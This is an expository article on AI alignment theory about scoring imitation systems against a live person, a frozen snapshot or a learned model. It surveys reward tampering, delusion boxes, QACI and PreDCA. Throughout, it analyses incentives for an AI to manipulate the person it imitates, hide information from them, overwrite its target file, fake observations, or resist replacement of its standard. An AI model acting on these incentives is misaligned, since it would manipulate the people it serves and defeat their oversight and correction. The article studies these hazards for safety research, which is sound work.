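# Scoring imitation against a frozen snapshot or learned model of a person

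## How an imitation score can reward changing the person

An imitator is a machine-learning system trained or rewarded for doing what a particular person would do. It may draft a manager's replies or sort a moderator's queue, and in more ambitious proposals it would answer any question as a trusted adviser would. Imitation appeals to safety researchers because it doesn't require them to write human values down as a formal goal. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system that correctly did what a trusted human would have done, given time to think, would lead to an outcome no worse than if that human had the system's capabilities.

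Training an imitator requires a score that rises as its output gets closer to the person's. But the person reads that output and may change because of it. The imitator can therefore raise its score by learning the person better or by making the person easier to match. One proposed remedy is to compare the output with a fixed standard, either the person as they were at training time or the system's current model of them. Critics would keep comparing it with the living person and address the influence in other ways.

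### Notation and the logarithmic score

Taylor and colleagues consider a system that answers a question in each of a series of rounds and has a stock of earlier questions that the person has already answered. They ask whether anyone can define a measurable objective on which better imitation always earns a better score, and they worry about perverse ways of scoring well, such as operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have said. Influence is a related failure, in which the imitator changes the person's answer rather than discovering it.

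The situation, x, is the input to which the person or the imitator responds, and a is a possible response. The person's state of mind at time t is θt. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this symbol for everything that affects how someone evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The paper attaches a reward function to each state of mind. For imitation, it is natural to attach a response distribution instead, where π_θt(a|x) is the probability that the person, in state θt, gives response a in situation x. The imitator has its own distribution, q(a|x), and the target is the distribution or recorded response the scorer compares it with.

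The usual yardstick is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the response the person actually made. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out, its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower losses are better. Averaged over the responses of a target p, the loss is

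L(q, p) = −Σ p(a|x) ln q(a|x) = H(p) + D(p, q)

where the sum runs over the possible responses. D measures the mismatch between imitator and target, and it is zero only when the two agree. H is the target's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the target is. Someone who always gives the same answer has zero entropy, while someone who decides between two answers by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers. Even a perfect imitator pays H, because it cannot know which way a coin will land.

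If p is fixed, H is constant and the imitator can improve its score only by reducing D. Statisticians therefore call the logarithmic score strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. When the imitator can affect the person, it can improve its score by reducing either H or D.

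### The borderline requests

Suppose a person approves 60% of borderline requests, such as expense claims that fall just outside the rules, and nothing in a request indicates whether they will approve it. An imitator that gives approval a probability of 60% loses 0.511 nats when the person approves and 0.916 when they refuse. Its average loss is 0.673 nats, the lowest possible for any forecast.

If the imitator then nudges the person into approving 95% of claims, perhaps by putting the sympathetic details of each claim at the top of its summary, the best possible average loss against the changed person falls from 0.673 to 0.199. About 30% of that gain requires no change in the imitator's forecasts. If it kept forecasting 60%, its average loss would still fall to 0.531, because refusals had become rare. The rest comes from raising the forecast to 95%.

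The score can reward pushing a person towards rejection as much as towards approval. If the imitator had pushed the person down to approving 5%, the minimum loss would again be 0.199, whereas a push from 60% to 50% would raise it slightly. The score also doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. The loss is the same whether a person reaches 95% because they have finally understood the expenses policy or because slanted summaries have worn them down.

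Whether nudging improves the total score also depends on how many requests are counted. Nudging may worsen the score while it is under way, since a person in transition is hard to predict. If it worsened the score by 5 nats in total, the later improvement of 0.474 nats per request would make up for that by the eleventh request afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show the same effect of looking further ahead with an invented user, Bob, whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first step earns a reward of −100 from Bob as he is, and later steps earn +100 from Bob as he has become, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting him.

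Researchers first described the problem largely in connection with recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observe that a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, examine a related incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, since a system rewarded for satisfaction gains when people become content with little. An imitator similarly gains when people's behavior becomes more regular.

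A forecast can itself move the person, without a separate nudge. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a yes-or-no event whose probability drifts a fraction α of the way towards the announced forecast. Chan proves that for any strictly proper score, the honest forecast is not the best one when the true probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and not equal to one half, even if the forecaster risks an audit and a penalty for misreporting. In his simulations with drift, forecasters exaggerate, going too high when the true probability is above one half and too low when it is below.

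In Chan's model, with α at one half and no audits, the forecast with the best logarithmic score for the borderline requests is about 82%. Its average loss is 0.638, against 0.673 for the honest forecast of 60%. But it moves the person's approval rate only to about 71%, so the imitator has both changed the person and misdescribed them. The direction in which forecasters shade their answers depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, people react to a confident forecast in a way that pulls the probability back towards one half, and the forecasters shade their answers the opposite way.

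Requiring forecasts to come true would not remove the incentive to influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose predictions about a bank run affect whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each become accurate if published. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is 0.325 nats for 10% or 90% and 0.673 nats for 60%, so a forecaster free to choose among the three has reason to avoid 60%, the most uncertain.

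### Three targets

Designers can use three things as p. The live target is the person at the moment of scoring, after any influence the imitator has had. A frozen snapshot is the person as they were at training time, which designers might represent with a record of answers, a fitted model or a formal definition. The present model, M_k, is the imitator's prediction at step k of how the person responds, which it can revise as observations come in. Scoring against M_k is a form of belief-based reward, which an agent computes from its model of the world instead of from raw observations.

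The table gives average losses in nats after the nudge, when the living person approves 95% of the time. The present model starts at 60% and moves to 95% if the imitator learns from the person's new behaviour.

| Target | Loss | What can move the target | Imitator answers 60% | Imitator answers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | L(q, π_θt) | Anything that changes the person | 0.531 | 0.199 |
| Frozen snapshot | L(q, π_θ0) | Nothing | 0.673 | 1.229 |
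| Present model | L(q, M_k) | Revision after new observations | 0.673 before revision, 0.531 after | 1.229 before revision, 0.199 after |

With the target frozen at 60%, the floor stays at 0.673 whatever happens to the person. If an imitator follows the person to 95%, the mismatch adds 0.556 to its score, for a total of 1.229. The present model, M_k, behaves like a snapshot while the imitator uses it unchanged to judge its options, and resembles the live target once new answers come in. An imitator that outputs M_k reaches the floor by construction, so only the new answers keep the score tied to the person.

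An online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, contains a version of each fixed target. It first proposes recording a household of people responding at a keyboard, finding the most probable model of their behaviour, and freezing that model once the designers are satisfied. A later variant keeps learning. If the expected information gain from seeing what the people would do exceeds a set amount, the system hands the decision back to them and updates on their answer. Otherwise it acts on its current model of them.

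### Incentive and side effect

An influence incentive is a reason, created by the score, to change the person. Side-effect influence is change that the imitator causes without improving its score. Suppose designers score an imitator against the frozen 60%, and it forecasts 60%. Because of this help, the person reads each claim less carefully and drifts up to 70%. The loss is still 0.673, so the drift is a side effect. Against the live target, the same drift would lower the minimum achievable loss to 0.611, and an imitator that could foresee this would have a reason to encourage the drift.

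Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use causal diagrams to distinguish an incentive to influence something from the ability to influence it. An agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. Cutting the chain removes the incentive, but the agent may still influence that part. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps people safe only where side effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They offer no way to prove that a person's beliefs or preferences are stable.

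Carroll and colleagues use a wider definition. They compare how a person's state of mind evolves under a policy with how it would have evolved had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's state of mind evolves. On that definition, the drift to 70% would count as incentivised if no equally accurate imitator could avoid it, even though the score doesn't reward it. Some of the disagreement over whether fixed targets work arises because writers use different definitions.

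An incentive can also exist without any system acting on it. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner predicts two random quantities, both centred on zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other less variable at the next step and so reduces later losses. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods did not exploit this. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best performers in a group of learners. In a simulated recommender, the same addition produced earlier and larger drift in users' interests. Because the researchers had built that drift into the simulation, the experiment provides little evidence about how easily real people change. It does show that changing the training method can bring out behaviour that the score already rewarded. A system that learns only from a fixed stock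 of past answers has no such incentive, because its outputs cannot alter the data.

### Tampering with a reward and changing a standard

Influence on an imitated person looks like a case of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward function the designers intended from the one the machine runs. In its running example, an agent should bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area, but it can reach the switches that set its reward. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to make rocks count as well and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 3, while the intended function still gives −1. Because the tampering doesn't change the intended function, anyone who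 has that function can measure the damage. One remedy the paper studies is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent evaluates all future outcomes by the reward function it has now.

When the target is a live person, their current responses are the only standard. If the person moves from 60% to 95% and the imitator answers 95%, the match is perfect and the score is accurate. An observer can say that something has gone wrong only by comparing the person with who they were at 60%, or with who they would have become without the imitator.

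A designer may reasonably intend the uninfluenced person as the standard, and fixing the target builds that choice into the score. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the imitator, and a fixed target penalizes following those changes too. If the person would have come to approve 75% of requests anyway, an imitator that keeps up with them has a loss of 0.727 against the snapshot, while one that ignores the change has a loss of 0.673.

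Four disputes divide the supporters of the three targets:

- Supporters of a fixed target hold that it removes the reason to change the person, while critics reply that the best-scoring behaviour may still require changing them.
- Once the person has changed, nobody can put a new question to the person who set the standard, and it is unclear how anyone would then find errors in the target.
- A model that learns from later observations stays up to date, but some of those observations may be answers that the imitator has itself shaped.
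- Any model of a person is imperfect, and a system that optimises hard against one may settle on responses that the model favours and the person would never have given.

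## The case for scoring against the person at training time

Nothing an imitator does can change how the person would have responded at training time, because that time came before all of its actions. If designers score the imitator against the person as they were then, it can improve its score on any given request only by imitating better. Designers therefore don't have to detect manipulation or distinguish it from education. This protection against manipulation also doesn't weaken as the imitator becomes more capable, because even a more persuasive imitator can't influence the past.

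A frozen snapshot can still give new answers, because π_θ0(a|x) describes how the person would respond to any situation x, including one that contains new information. If the company relaxes its expenses policy a year after training, designers can put the new policy into x, and the target becomes what the person at training time would have done after reading it. Someone who approved 60% of borderline requests under the old rules might approve 75% under the new ones with no change in θ0. In this sense, a snapshot can include how a person changes their mind. It leaves out changes that nobody can write into x as information, such as the effect of ten more years in the job.

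### From self-rewriting programs to a fixed standard

The idea that an agent should judge its future by a standard it already has comes from research on programs that can rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can change any part of its own code once it finds a proof that switching to the new code has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. The machine measures utility with its current utility function, a formula that assigns a value to outcomes. That function is part of the code, so the machine may replace it, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

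Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent agents would try to preserve their goals, since a future self is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal version of this argument, concluding that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

Goal preservation turns out to depend on how the agent calculates the value of its plans. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use the example of a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. They compare three kinds of agent:

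- A hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Sending the command is therefore an optimal move.
- An ignorant agent values the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if its way of choosing them could not change. It calculates the same value whether or not it sends the command, so it may send it by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts that later moves will follow from whatever function it has by then. It doesn't send the command, because an agent satisfied with any position would play bad chess.

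Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function alone. For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, which is a more useful guarantee when nobody controls how an agent chooses among optimal policies. The theorem doesn't cover the information that the utility function receives, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board.

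An imitator scored against the live person resembles the hedonistic agent. It evaluates its later answers by how well they match the person as they will be then, so it can change the standard by changing the person.

### Rocks and diamonds

The later work on reward tampering, from 2021, suggests that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent interfering with its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues call his solution current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise the expected value of

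Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where the sum runs over the future steps t = k+1 to m, S_t is the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t is the parameter that determines the reward function in use at that step. The agent can increase this sum by bringing about better states or by altering the later values of Θ. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces the objective with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

so that the parameter in force when the agent makes its plan applies to every future state. A different Θ_k might give the agent more reward, but Θ_k took its value before the agent chose its action, and the agent can no longer influence it. The case for a frozen target rests on the same fact about the order of events.

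The rocks and diamonds example shows what the change does. The switches are two squares on a grid, one holding the weight for rocks and the other the weight for diamonds. When the agent steps on a switch, that weight flips between +1 and −1. The weights start the wrong way round, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, who also occupies a square, the weights change to the intended values. The agent can avoid this correction by walking around the user.

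A current-reward-function agent, unlike an ordinary one, gains nothing by making both rocks and diamonds count toward its reward, but its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later actions. Since Θ_k can change from one step to the next, the agent may act time-inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds.

An agent that considers time-inconsistency, like the realistic chess player, predicts that its later actions will follow its later weights. Judged by its initial weights, a visit to the user would make it collect the wrong things, so it avoids the user, keeps its initial weights and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency, like the ignorant chess player, plans as if its present weights would govern all its later actions. It also plans to gather rocks at first, but it has no reason to avoid the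 user, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

The table gives the reward for the final state of the goal area, assuming that each agent brings in exactly what its final weights reward.

| Agent | Final weights (rock, diamond) | Goal area | Reward by initial weights | Reward the agent observes | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1, +1 | Two rocks, one diamond | 1 | 3 | −1 |
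| Considers time-inconsistency | +1, −1 | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores time-inconsistency | −1, +1 | One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does worst by the designers' standard, because that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues state the general results as two claims, each of which depends on assumptions about the reward function. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to reward. According to Claim 2, an agent that considers time-inconsistency can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. According to Claim 3, an agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. Designers who fear accidental damage to a good reward function may prefer the agent in Claim 2, while those who expect to correct mistakes may prefer the one in Claim 3.

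### Putting a person in place of the parameter

Everitt and colleagues prove their claims for reward functions. Applying those claims to a person whom a system imitates is an inference that takes three steps.

The first is to write the imitation score as a reward with a parameter. For a forecast q in situation x and a person in state of mind θ, the reward is R(q, x; θ) = −L(q, π_θ), where L is the loss. Here θ takes the place of Θ, and the situation and forecast take the place of the state of the world. The live target then gives the objective Σ R(q_t, x_t; θ_t), where the imitator's actions can change θ_t.

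The next step is to replace θ_t with θ_k, the person's state when the imitator makes its plan. Nudging the person from approving 60% of borderline requests to approving 95% then no longer lowers the imitator's loss. The loss stays the same if the imitator keeps forecasting 60%, and rises if it forecasts 95% to match the changed person.

But θ_k changes when the person does, which gives an imitator that considers time-inconsistency an incentive to prevent the change. Suppose the person is on course to move from 60% to 75% for reasons of their own. The imitator predicts that its later self will follow them and forecast 75%, which scores 0.054 nats worse per request by today's standard. It could avoid that loss by keeping the person at 60%, perhaps by withholding the information that would have changed their mind. In Claim 2, the gridworld agent has this incentive to protect two numbers, but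 here the system has a reason to stop someone from learning. An imitator that ignores time-inconsistency lacks this incentive, but its standard still follows every change in the person, including changes the imitator caused by accident.

Setting k to zero permanently produces the frozen snapshot, Σ R(q_t, x_t; θ_0). This goes further than current-reward-function optimisation, which allows the standard to change between steps. Because the imitator's later selves all use the same objective, the time-inconsistency disappears and the imitator gains nothing by holding the person at 60% to constrain those later selves. However, no later visit to the user will correct a bad standard. If the snapshot was taken in a month when the person was unusually careless, the imitator will keep reproducing that carelessness, much as the agent in the gridworld keeps collecting rocks.

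Designers could replace a bad snapshot with a better one if the imitator doesn't resist. According to the 2016 paper, a realistic agent will resist changes to an incorrect utility function, and if learning about values means changing that function, the agent will try to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An imitator that expects its snapshot to be replaced has the same reason to resist, unless its designers make it ignore how the replacement would affect its later behaviour.

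### Three assumptions about the parameter

Claims 2 and 3 require the reward function to be private and state-based, and Claim 2 also requires it to be uninformative. A pair of numbers in a computer can easily meet these requirements, but a person meets them less well.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example of one that isn't private, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. A reward function that depends on a living person's state of mind normally isn't private either, because that state of mind affects everything the person does, such as paying claims, advising colleagues and deciding whether to keep using the imitator. The person at training time affected the world too, and may have written half of the expenses policy, but the imitator can't change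 what they did then. Freezing the target removes the living person from the scoring function but leaves them in the environment, where they help to determine which requests arrive next, so the imitator may still have another reason to change them.

An uninformative reward function doesn't help the agent predict what will happen next once it knows the current state and its own action. If the function is informative, an agent that considers time-inconsistency might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction. People know a lot about the world. A manager, for example, may know which employees pad their claims and that an audit is due in March, so the imitator could learn a good deal from how the manager responds to a provocation.

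With a frozen target, the same mixing of person and world causes trouble earlier, when designers build the snapshot. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a proposal for imitating a particular human, identifies this as its biggest obstacle. The features that designers supply must screen off the outside world so that the model has to predict only the person, which requires a very carefully constructed learning environment. Suppose a manager's approvals fell in December because the department had run out of money, but the recorded situations don't mention the budget. A model fitted to those decisions may attribute the fall to the manager's judgement.

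The last requirement, that the reward function be state-based, means that the reward at step t depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the parameter at that step. Formally, the frozen score passes, because it compares the forecast with π_θ0 and doesn't refer to θ_t. But the state and the parameter are hard to separate. Everitt and colleagues suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be the state of the whole universe, which would include the person's brain. The person's later mind can also enter through the situation. If they ask the imitator how to become more patient, the right answer depends on how patient they are now, but π_θ0 gives their earlier self's response to a description of who they have become.

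The imitator cannot alter θ0. This part of the result carries over most securely because it follows from the order of events, without any of the three assumptions. The broader conclusion, that the imitator has no reason to influence the person, relies on assumptions that a living person often violates.

### A record, a model or a definition

Designers need something to represent the past person, because they cannot place that person inside a scoring program. The three main options differ in how much of the protection they keep.

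A record is a list of situations and the responses the person gave, such as the keyboard log in *Just Imitate Humans?*. It contains actual behaviour, so it involves no theory of the person, but it can score the imitator only on situations that occurred. It also contains decisions rather than probabilities, so the probabilities have to be estimated. If a manager's true approval rate is 60%, the rate among 1,000 independent recorded decisions will typically differ from it by about 1.5 percentage points. With 25 decisions, the difference will typically be about 10 points.

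Designers can fit a model to the person's record, freeze the model, and use it to supply π_θ0(a|x) for situations the person never met. The model can therefore predict a response to a new expenses policy, which the record cannot. But the prediction is an estimate of what the person would have done, and the person as they were then is no longer there to confirm it.

A frozen snapshot and a learned model are both files that exist now. The imitator can't change the past person, but it may be able to change a file that describes them. If it could overwrite the file with the profile of someone who approves everything, it could easily score well. Designers can keep the file out of reach, or apply Schmidhuber's rule and have the imitator judge every plan, including a plan to overwrite the file, by the file's present contents.

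A formal definition instead specifies the target mathematically as whatever a certain person would have answered at a certain time. The system may be unsure what the definition implies and revise its estimates, but overwriting a file doesn't change the quantity it is trying to estimate. In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish between protecting a reward by evaluating the future with the current version of a variable and protecting it by using a latent variable, an unobserved quantity outside the agent's influence. They note that latent variables are harder to specify and take more computation to optimise. A definition of a past person has both problems, and two proposals show how researchers have tried to write one.

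### QACI: locating a person through a question and an answer

In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a computer generates a large file of random data, called the question. A person opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back a file containing an answer. The AI begins to act only after the answer arrives, and its goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

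The two files identify one place and time in the world, and the person who was responding there, because a long random string is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. The original question is meaningless, and the AI isn't supposed to learn the person's character from this single exchange. It can use whatever other evidence it has about them to estimate what they would say.

Leake and Persson, working at an organisation called Orthogonal, turned the procedure into mathematics. They begin with a set of possible universes, each a computation that starts from an initial state and runs forward, and they give more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe, the definition does the following:

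1. It searches for the question file, using pairs of short programs. One program takes a complete state of the world and splits it into the file and a remainder, τ, which holds everything else. The other program puts them back together.
2. It replaces the file with a new question, q′, of the same length, and reassembles the world around it. The result is a counterfactual state of the world in which the person is about to open a different file.
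3. It runs that universe forward and searches its future for an answer carrying a signature. The signed answer has the form Hash(answer ‖ q′) ‖ answer, where ‖ joins two strings and Hash is a function that is deliberately expensive to compute. The signature ties the answer to this particular question.
4. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that assigns a score to each action the AI could take.

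The first counterfactual question might ask for a good way of scoring actions. Nobody could answer that well in a day, so the person can instead reply with a formula that calls the procedure again with a new question containing their notes. In another copy of the same day, the person continues from those notes. This can repeat for as many days as they need, with each copy starting from the same morning. If the file is a gigabyte long, each copy can pass on up to a gigabyte of notes.

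Leake and Persson use these answers to obtain a goal, not as responses for an imitator to match. The construction could also define a frozen snapshot, though this is again an inference. If q′ contains a borderline expense claim, the distribution of located answers gives π_θ0(a|x). The snapshot would cover a day instead of an instant, so the person could look up the policy or reconsider before deciding. The AI was inactive during the original interval, so it could not have influenced the person who answers.

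The main objections concern whether the search will find the right person. It covers every possible universe in the set, and the question file may occur in more than one place. There could be a backup copy, or someone hostile could generate the same data inside a simulation and supply their own answers. To reduce this risk, Leake and Persson's definition favours programs that are simple and quick to run, and counterfactual worlds that share much of their past with the actual one. When several states contain the file, the definition selects those closest in time to a reference point, to make it harder for attackers to divert the search to their own copies.

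It also uses two large bodies of data to identify the world the AI is running in. The computer produces one before the question and the other between the question and launch, and the definition requires them to occur in a consistent order. For now, Leake and Persson rely on these data being distinctive enough. They considered also tying the search to the AI's own output or running code, but were not sure this would prevent the failures they were worried about.

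A small error in location may also affect every decision. One option in the formalisation is to average the scores from all the candidate locations. If 5% of the weight falls on locations where a hostile party supplies the answers, that party has a 5% share in the rating of every action. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule might work better, because it could limit threats from one set of scores against the others.

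Even in the right world, replacing the file may also change other things. The definition requires the remainder, τ, to stay the same, but τ is whatever the first program produces, so a program with a strange encoding could keep τ constant while altering something else in the room. The preference for simple programs makes such encodings less likely but doesn't rule them out. Over a long chain of counterfactual days, the person will also eventually fall ill or type nonsense into the answer file. Asking many slightly different versions of each question would make the procedure less dependent on any one day.

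### PreDCA: inferring what the past person wanted

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed another formal definition, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives it the newer name Physicalist Superimitation. The definition uses a mathematical framework in which an AI forms hypotheses about the physical world and about which programs, including people, are running in it.

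Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the AI first looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who switched it on is a precursor, and their cat may be one too, because it could have chewed through the power cable. The AI then works out which precursor is the user and infers a utility function from that person's behaviour. It looks for a function that the behaviour serves well, with a penalty for complexity. Soto gives the example of a shopper who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. A function that lists those four items in order fits perfectly, but "pick red things" is simpler and a more natural account of the shopper's choices.

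Soto says the AI uses only the user's actions from before the AI existed, to stop it from tampering with their preferences. Kosoy's own definition produces a similar cut-off by counting an agent as a precursor only if the AI would not have existed had that agent acted differently. If the AI later modifies people, the unmodified people are still its precursors and the modified ones are not.

In a later refinement of PreDCA, Kosoy suggests picking out the user from the many precursors by finding the one in closest two-way contact with the AI, someone who sees its output and whose actions quickly reach it. This contact happens after the AI has started, although Kosoy restricts it to a short period. PreDCA thus takes the person's values from the past but may use the first moments of operation to decide whose values to take, whereas QACI completes its identifying data before launch.

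QACI uses the answers the person would have given, mistakes included, and relies on them to correct those mistakes over many counterfactual days, whereas PreDCA tries to infer what the person was trying to achieve. If a manager approves only 60% of borderline requests because they get tired and refuse everything after four o'clock, a snapshot of their responses will include the late refusals, but a successful inference about their goals would exclude those refusals. PreDCA is therefore a less suitable target for strict imitation, and it is more vulnerable to errors in deciding what counts as a mistake.

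According to Soto, PreDCA works only if serving the utility functions of people alive now leaves room for later moral development, or if the resulting lock-in is acceptable. A defender of fixed targets can reply that people already have views about how they would like to keep learning, and that a good definition of the target would include those views. This reply works only if the definition captures how people would revise their values, which a utility function inferred from past behaviour may not do.

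## The case for scoring against the system's present model of the person

A model that the system keeps revising can follow the person as they change, and the revisions can correct errors that a frozen snapshot would keep. The imitator judges each plan by M_k, its current prediction of how the person responds. A learning program revises this model as new answers come in, and the imitator judges later plans by the revised version.

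The present model can also score an answer to any request, including a hypothetical one, without waiting for the person to respond. And the imitator can't improve its score under M_k by interfering with the log or camera that records the person's answers. Hibbard first proposed the idea to address this problem in agents that might falsify their own observations.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and can rewrite everything the agent observes. The agent supplies the box's program as part of each action, and at first the program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would reprogram the box.

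A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of what it observes, so the agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1. It does this at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations uses the box to fake them. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, uses the box to produce a predictable sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent is the one exception, because it gains most from observations that rule out its existing hypotheses, and it can learn nothing about the outside world from the box.

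The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of these to an imitator. Both earn their score by forecasting what comes next, the agent from its environment and the imitator from a manager. The imitator can make its task easier by falsifying the record of the manager's answers, as the delusion box would, or by making the manager more predictable while leaving the record accurate. A defence against false records may not stop the imitator from changing the manager in this way.

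### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model. He gives the example of judging his dogs' happiness when they are out of sight. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Deceiving his own eyes would not make the dogs happier. Likewise, an agent whose model includes its own actions does not treat what it sees after switching on a delusion box as evidence about the world.

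His main worked example is itself a kind of imitation task. Three yes-or-no variables follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and earns 1 when its action matches the third, which is hidden. It can also override its own observations. If P is the probability it gives to the hidden variable being true, the most it can expect to earn at that step is

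max(P, 1 − P)

which is 0.5 when it has no idea and 1 when it is certain. To earn more, the agent has to "sharpen" its probabilities, in Hibbard's word. Overriding its observations would blur them, because it would no longer notice the occasional errors in the cycle, so it leaves its sensors alone. In another example, the agent can predict the next value of a variable on three steps out of four. It expects 0.875 per step with its sensors working and 0.5 with the box switched on.

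Hibbard presents these as examples and doesn't prove that agents in general will avoid self-delusion. The reason to keep observing also disappears in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything without looking.

A more serious limit for imitation is that Hibbard, to keep the mathematics short, assumed the agent's actions do not affect the three variables. If the agent could hold the hidden variable at "true", it could raise P to 1 and its model would be perfectly accurate. An imitator's hidden variable is the person's next answer, which the imitator can often affect. Model-based utility therefore removes the incentive to falsify the record but not the incentive to influence the person's answers.

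Even the protection against false records depends on what the utility function refers to. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent has no incentive to corrupt its sensors if its utility depends only on the rest of the world. But a model of the world may include the sensors, and an agent whose utility function counts whatever they report will have an incentive to corrupt them. Designers of an imitator would have to score it against the model's prediction of what the person would answer, rather than the model's prediction of what the log will contain. Everitt and Hutter warn that such distinctions may be hard to draw inside a neural network, whose internal states people can't easily read. An imitator's designers have an advantage here because they can directly inspect the response probabilities its model produces.

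### Belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal in their 2021 work on reward tampering. Each agent summarises the history so far in a belief state, B_t, which holds what the agent needs to predict future observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. The designers feed the belief state, instead of the observations, into the reward function. Observations then matter because they keep the beliefs tied to reality.

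In a variant of the rocks and diamonds gridworld, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view. A reward for visible diamonds encourages it to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area. If the agent tracks the real diamond's position, a suitable reward based on its beliefs removes this incentive. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain reward by entering belief states that the function misreads.

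Retraining can cause such a misreading. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the agent is 90% confident that it is state 1. One predictive model may represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function treats the first number as the probability of state 1, it will encourage the opposite behaviour when the agent switches models, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. The agent can therefore become time-inconsistent while its reward function stays the same.

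Everitt and colleagues derive two results about how agents respond to this. Both assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. Under Claim 8, an agent that considers time-inconsistency may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, so that its later selves pursue the same objective. It could also accept a new model if the reward function changed to match. Under Claim 9, an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

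The problem of swapped labels need not arise for M_k, because "60% approve" means the same thing in every version. But a revision from 60% to 75% changes which answer scores best, so an imitator that considers time-inconsistency has a reason to prevent the revision. It could do this by stopping the person's new answers from reaching the learning program, without having to keep the person at 60%.

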